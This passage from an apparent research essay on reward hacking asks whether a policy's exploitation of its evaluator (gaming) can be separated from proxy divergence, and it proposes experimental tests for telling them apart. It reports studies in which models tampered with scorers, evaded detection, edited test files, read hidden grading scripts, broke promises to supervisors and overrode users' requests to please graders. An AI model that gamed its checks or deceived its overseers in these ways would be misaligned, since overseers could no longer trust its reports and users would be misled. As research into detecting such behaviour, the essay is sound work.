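so retraining adds b·d·log k. With illustrative values of b = 0.1, d = 10 and k = 4, that is about 1.4. If a = 0.3, training against a single reward model would give a gold reward of 0.70, while four rounds would give 2.08. Retraining doesn't change the part of the formula that depends on a, so it would not recover what regressional failure costs.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Constant coefficients are a strong assumption because they imply that each round can repeat the best result of the first, so four rounds would quadruple the highest achievable gold reward. A policy that has already improved usually has less left to gain, so a should fall even without gaming. The formula also predicts unlimited gains from ever more and shorter rounds, but Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum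 distance.

A policy that adapts to its evaluators could make b rise as well. It might learn from one reward model that confident detail earns points when nobody checks the facts, then use that tactic on the next reward model from the start. If b rose from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 over the four rounds, the final gold reward would be 1.40 instead of 2.08, which halves the benefit of retraining.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a much larger gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but some remained at the end under every design they tried. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, which is hard to reconcile with constant coefficients. Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the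 latest ones or a sample.

The policy used to start each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was reliable, whereas policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Retained knowledge of earlier evaluators could explain this, but so could old habits, and restarting removes both. Wolf and colleagues also note that continued training can leave a policy with too little variety in its answers for later rounds to improve. For such a small policy, habits or lost variety seem more likely than reasoning about evaluators.

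Retraining the reward model is a form of the repeated refitting studied in performative prediction. It can likewise settle on a reward model that fits the policy's current answers but doesn't produce the best policy. The coding model gives more direct evidence of adaptation, though it adapted to tests rather than to a learned reward model. It switched to whichever weakness researchers left in the tests, and it could still explain its exploits after training on the gold reward.

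*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) followed research agents through five rounds of evaluation. Direct leakage fell from 84% to 57% of the runs that involved hacking, while tampering with the scorer roughly doubled and the evasion rate rose from 4.7% to 19.6%. The agents and tasks changed from round to round, so the increase could be due to which agents and tasks remained, to agents learning to avoid detection, or both.

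## Tests for telling the two mechanisms apart

Gaming and proxy divergence could be separate in four senses, and an answer for one of them does not settle the others. Padded answers illustrate all four:

- Separate kinds of event: every padded answer is a case of gaming or a case of proxy divergence, and never both.
- Separate causal contributions: if padding lowers the gold reward by 1 point, gaming causes a definite part of that point and proxy divergence causes the rest.
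- Separate internal processes: a policy that pads because it expects a grader to like long answers computes something different from one that pads out of habit, even if both write the same text.
- Separate remedies: some change to training or oversight reduces one sort of padding and leaves the other alone.

The two mechanisms could be different internal processes even if there is no definite way to divide the damage they cause together. Most remedies act on both mechanisms, so they are a poor guide to whether the two are separate in other senses.

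### The case against separation

Manheim and Garrabrant supply the main argument against treating gaming and proxy divergence as separate kinds of event. They list adversarial failure alongside three other types, but say an agent causes it by creating extremal effects, worsening regressional ones, or intervening on causes. Suppose one policy writes 900 words because it has learned that its grader rewards length, and another has drifted to 900 words out of habit. Both lose quality because the reward model has no data on answers that long. Gaming may therefore be one way of reaching the region where proxy and goal diverge, rather than a separate mechanism.

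An agent can also exploit ordinary noise in a metric. In one model of Campbell's law, the agent acts before the regulator selects. It favours states where the metric's error is positive and the agent's goal is met, and states where the error is negative and the goal is not met. Averaged over these states, the agent may have gained nothing. But the regulator then picks states with high scores, which tend to have positive errors, so the states it picks also tend to meet the agent's goal.

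Kai Fronsdal removes adversarial failure from the list for this reason in *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a blog post based on work for a Stanford course. He separates the mechanisms by which a proxy can fail from the processes that bring them about. The four mechanisms are regressional failure, extremal failure, tampering (the agent changes the causal links between proxy and goal) and generalisation (something other than the agent changes them). The process is naive if an agent is only trying to raise the proxy, and adversarial if an agent uses any of the mechanisms to serve a different goal that conflicts with the intended one.

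Fronsdal measures how well optimisation serves the true goal by the cosine of the angle between the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters and the direction that would raise the goal fastest. A cosine below 1 indicates a regressional loss, and a negative cosine over some stretch of training indicates an extremal one. A naive policy and an adversarial one could follow the same path and so have the same cosines. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what other goal the policy had, and Fronsdal calls this distinction an open question.

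His split does not quite match the one between proxy divergence and gaming. He would call a policy naive if it modeled its grader in detail and pursued only a high score, though that policy would be gaming in the sense used here.

The composition argument is convincing about kinds of event, but it doesn't apply to internal processes. Arson and faulty wiring burn a house down by the same chemistry, but an investigator can still try to find out which of them started the fire.

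A more serious difficulty is that training teaches the policy to exploit the evaluator's errors. If 1 in 10,000 of a policy's answers contains a certain exploit, about 0.16% of best-of-16 batches will contain it, and raising its share to half of all answers would take a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. Once training has raised the share to 1 in 100, 15% of batches contain it, and getting from there to half takes only 1.6 nats. Exploits therefore become easier to reach as optimisation proceeds, unlike in the economists' model, where a loan applicant's cost of manipulation stays the same.

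In an ordinary training run, optimisation pressure and the policy's knowledge of the evaluator rise together, so a record of the run can't show how much damage each of them did.

### The case for separation

If gaming depends on a model of the evaluator, researchers should be able to distinguish it from a habit in three ways. The gaming should change when the policy gets new information about the evaluator, even without further training. It should carry over to evaluators that weren't used in training, because a policy that can work out what one grader accepts can try to do the same with another. It should also weaken if researchers remove the representations it relies on. There is no reason to expect these results from a habit, though a habit can sometimes produce similar ones.

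The rate at which a policy exploits its evaluator is not enough to distinguish gaming from proxy divergence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time and a sibling model with more reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The extra training could have made exploits habitual, taught the model about its tests, or both. *EvalSafetyGap* argues against combining the exploitation of learned rewards, the exploitation of tests and tampering with the test environment into one rate. It also recommends that researchers report whether a policy could inspect its tests and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

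Five tests bear on the question more directly:

| Test | Prediction if only proxy divergence is at work | Prediction if gaming contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n from a policy not trained on the reward | About the same loss as reinforcement learning at the same proxy score | Less loss than reinforcement learning at the same proxy score |
| Telling the policy the rule, or withholding it | No change in behaviour | Behaviour follows what the policy believes about the rule |
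| Changing the evaluator without new reward | The old behaviour continues | Behaviour changes once the policy can detect the change |
| Transfer to an unseen evaluator | Exploits work only where the two evaluators share errors | The policy also exploits errors peculiar to the new evaluator |
| Removing evaluator knowledge | The loss stays the same | The loss shrinks and ability at the task remains |

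### Best-of-n from a policy not trained on the reward

The closest result for a learned reward model comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning have similar curves of gold reward against proxy reward. Best-of-n never changes the policy, so this similarity fits proxy divergence.

However, similar curves are less informative because there is a theoretical reason to expect them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL distance. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If β is 1, an exploit that scores 3 points more than an honest answer becomes about 20 times more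 likely relative to that answer, whether or not the policy contains any information about the reward model.

At that ideal endpoint, evaluator knowledge matters only through the starting probabilities. Real training stops before reaching it, so this knowledge could also affect which exploits the policy finds during training.

The main confound is the model's starting probabilities. Because its pretraining text covers graders, a language model may write some drafts to please one before any training on the reward, and best-of-n will select those drafts if they score well. The loss under best-of-n can therefore include gaming, and matching curves could mean that both methods exploit the same prior knowledge. A difference between the curves would also be ambiguous, because reinforcement learning builds up habits over many rounds, while best-of-n selects only once.

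Robots may offer a cleaner comparison, because their outputs are movements rather than text addressed to a reader. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, with a verifier choosing among the sampled actions. The paper also tests a softer rule, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. With 75 candidates, some softness settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by about 8 to 9 percentage points over the unsteered policy's 43.8%. Very soft selection lost most of that gain. The softer rule is a modest remedy, but it lets researchers vary optimisation pressure in small steps without changing the policy.

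### Telling the policy the rule, or withholding it

In this test, researchers leave the rewards unchanged and alter only what the policy believes about its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues come closest to this with contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the automated grader in OpenAI's training rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe a model acting on either preference, so that the copies don't merely imitate described behavior.

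The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only with a certain tool, after making it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. They did this for an early and a late checkpoint of o3, which are copies saved during its training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
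|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference between copies of the early checkpoint and a large one between copies of the late checkpoint. Since the documents came with no rewards, a habit of breaking promises can't explain why two copies of the same checkpoint behaved so differently. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy told that the grader wanted completion. One explanation is that it already assumed its grader wanted completion.

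This is strong evidence that a policy's beliefs about its grader can govern its behavior. However, it comes from checkpoints of one training run, which had no safety training, and the grader in the documents was fictional. The experiment measures obedience to a supposed grader, not how far a real reward model's score departs from its goal.

The contrast between two parties turned out to be necessary because, when an earlier version described only one party's preference, models drew conclusions about the others. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that serves its users could likewise adopt whatever a grader rewards because it assumes users want it too.

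Stating the rule in the prompt is simpler but can lead to a different mistake, because a policy that seems to ignore its grader may be trying to please another one. In transcripts the researchers selected, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test.

Withholding the rule is no easier, because the policy has already learned a good deal about graders in pretraining. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled episodes, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. "Rule unknown" can therefore mean only that the researchers added nothing to what the policy had already learned.

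A prompt can also act as a trigger. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the test code, and added an instruction about the loophole to the training prompts. The models exploited it almost every time during training, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. The models may have been using the information in the instruction, or its words may have set off a habit, since training had rewarded the exploit only when those words were present. Putting the same fact in unfamiliar words, or in a document instead of a prompt, would help distinguish these two explanations.

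If training continues after researchers tell the policy the rule, the information can affect what the policy learns as well as what it does. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on coding answers that all contained hacks. Prompts that asked for hacking during this training reduced hacking afterwards, while four instructions unrelated to hacking were much less effective. To isolate the effect of information, researchers therefore need to stop all reward training before they supply it.

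A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because a policy can state a belief that barely affects its behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the documents that failed to protect a model from wider misalignment still gave it a belief that held up under direct questioning, adversarial prompts and debate. Prompts with a similar message did protect against this misalignment in the same experiments.

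### Changing the evaluator without new reward

Researchers can also freeze the policy's parameters, replace the evaluator, and give the policy a way to detect the replacement. A policy acting out of habit would behave as before and lose points where the new evaluator is stricter. A policy that was gaming the old evaluator would change its behavior, but only after it noticed the replacement. If the policy has no evidence of the replacement, neither mechanism predicts a change, so the test can't distinguish them.

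When Beigi and colleagues changed the tests in their coding study, they kept training the policy on the new rewards, so those updates could explain why it switched to exploiting the remaining weakness. A cleaner test would freeze the policy at the same step-180 checkpoint and show it the new tests before it writes its program.

Some transcripts from o3 checkpoints resemble this version. Højmark and colleagues show one in which the model found a hidden grading script and added irrelevant text processing to its program because the script checked for it. In another, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. It seems unlikely that the model had practised either response to these particular rules. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, so they show that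 such behaviour occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

A language model with frozen parameters can still adapt to results that appear earlier in its context, so a policy could find a new exploit by trial and error without representing how the evaluator works. Researchers can guard against this by showing the policy the new tests but no results. They should also include a change that closes a loophole without opening another. A policy that keeps using the closed loophole after processing the tests is probably following a habit, though a weak policy might have failed to interpret them.

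### Transfer to an unseen evaluator

Many experiments score a policy with a judge that played no part in its training. *Rubric Dropout* does so every 20 steps, on questions outside the training set. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each answer, and the researchers track the share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. This detects over-optimisation well, but a policy that games the training judge has no reason to tailor its answers to a second judge it has no information about. Gaming and proxy divergence therefore predict the same fall in the second judge's score.

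Even a score that holds up under a new judge needs careful interpretation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies for medical consultations. Their coverage score rose by 5 points, but their appropriateness score, which used criteria withheld from training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. Scores from a judge in the same family as the training reward also fell, but by less. When the two judges are this similar, it is easy to mistake a weakness they share for a policy's skill at gaming unfamiliar judges.

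To test properly for gaming, researchers would describe the new evaluator to the policy and collect fresh answers. They could plant an error in the new evaluator that the old one lacked, much as Marks and colleagues held some biases out of training, and see whether the policy exploited that error immediately.

The closest result comes from models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models documents describing a grader's harmless preference about whether to build Python lists with a compact expression or a longer loop. The reward hacker made from gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 points towards the stated preference, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi K2.5 reward hacker shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. A habit of editing test files does not explain these larger shifts,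 so the training seems to have strengthened something more general. But the documents stated the preference outright, so the models did not have to discover a weakness, and no such grader ever scored them.

Transfer between kinds of exploit is less direct evidence. In auditing experiments, Beigi and colleagues found that code exploits spread to sycophancy and that the reverse also happened. Training only on sycophancy raised a model's gaming of code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Flattering a user and fooling a test have little in common on the surface, which counts against a single shared habit. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a rival explanation, in which models learn to target features that evaluators consistently reward, and these features allow an exploit to carry over from one task to another. Another possibility is that training on any exploit weakens restraints that earlier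 fine-tuning had imposed on all of them.

### Removing evaluator knowledge

The most direct test of a policy's internal processes is to delete its representation of its evaluator, if researchers can do so. If the policy then stops exploiting the evaluator but still does the task well, that representation was causing the exploits.

The closest result again comes from the coding study by Beigi and colleagues, in which removing directions from the activations reduced hacking but also increased ordinary failures. Højmark and colleagues summarise a related finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. The model's activations differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

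A lower reward suggests that the model was using this information to score well, but not that it was exploiting the evaluator. Beigi and colleagues point out that a policy can use information about an evaluator cooperatively, to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the task. Removing that information could reduce legitimate solutions as well as exploits.

One control would be to repeat the removal on tasks with complete tests, where exploits gain nothing. Removing knowledge that serves only gaming should not hurt performance on these tasks, so a drop would mean that the removal also affected something broader. Some broader loss is likely because the abilities overlap. Scores for predicting what the tests accept and for explaining the tests' gaps had a correlation of 0.58, so trying to remove one ability will probably disturb the other.

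The test can also miss gaming that has become a habit. A policy may start padding because it reasons about graders, then keep padding without that reasoning. Deleting its knowledge of graders would then leave the padding unchanged, which could wrongly suggest that the padding never depended on that knowledge, when it only stopped depending on it later.

### Why gaming may have no fixed share of the damage

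Suppose that researchers overcame all these confounds and could set optimisation pressure and knowledge of the scoring rule independently. They could then measure goal loss, the fall in true quality, in each of four conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| | Rule unknown | Rule known | Added by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pressure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strong pressure | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
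| Added by pressure | 0.8 | 1.9 | |

The loss rises by 2.2 when the pressure goes from weak to strong and the rule goes from unknown to known. Stronger pressure alone adds 0.8, and knowledge of the rule alone adds 0.3. The remaining 1.1 appears only when both are present, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

In this example, gaming therefore has a definite effect at each level of pressure but no single share of the rise, because its share depends on whether knowledge or pressure is added first. If knowledge is added first, it contributes 0.3 of the 2.2, or 14%. If it is added after pressure, it contributes 1.4, or 64%. Averaging the two orders gives 39%, but that average is a convention and doesn't describe what the policy did.

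An interaction like this is plausible, because knowledge lets a policy locate the evaluator's errors and pressure determines how far training exploits them. The lending formula from Hennessy and Goodhart has the same structure. Halving the cost of manipulation from 4 to 2 raises score inflation from 1 point to 2 when the slope is 2, and from 4 points to 8 when the slope is 4.

The interaction would vanish if the loss under strong pressure with the rule known were 1.3. Knowing the rule would add 0.3 at either level of pressure, which is 27% of the total rise of 1.1, whichever factor is changed first. This could happen if knowing the rule led to one fixed trick, such as ending every answer with a compliment to the grader. Harder training would then have to cause separate damage without making the trick more frequent or harmful.

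The size of the interaction also depends on how researchers compare losses. In ratios, knowledge multiplies the loss by 2.5 under weak pressure and by 2.4 under strong pressure, so there is hardly any interaction, and there would be none if the second ratio were also 2.5. It could then be a stable causal finding that knowing the rule multiplies the loss by about 2.5, even though this doesn't divide the loss into shares. Developers who care about the total would still find that knowledge adds far more loss under strong pressure.

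If the amount of training can stand in for optimisation pressure, the o3 checkpoints show an interaction between that pressure and beliefs about the grader. The same difference in beliefs changed the rate of promise-breaking by 16 points in early checkpoints and 78 points in late ones. The interaction also holds in odds ratios. The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 later. Late checkpoints also differ from early ones in other ways, possibly including how well they absorb documents. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations for a similar trend in coding style and found none of them adequate.

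Measuring all four conditions for a real reward model would be harder, because strong pressure can teach a policy what the evaluator accepts. Suppose the policy learns the rule in half of the training runs meant to combine strong pressure with an unknown rule. The average loss in that condition would be 1.7 instead of 1.0, and knowing the rule would appear to add 0.7 instead of 1.4. If weaker training taught the policy less, the study would underestimate gaming most under strong pressure, where gaming does the most harm.
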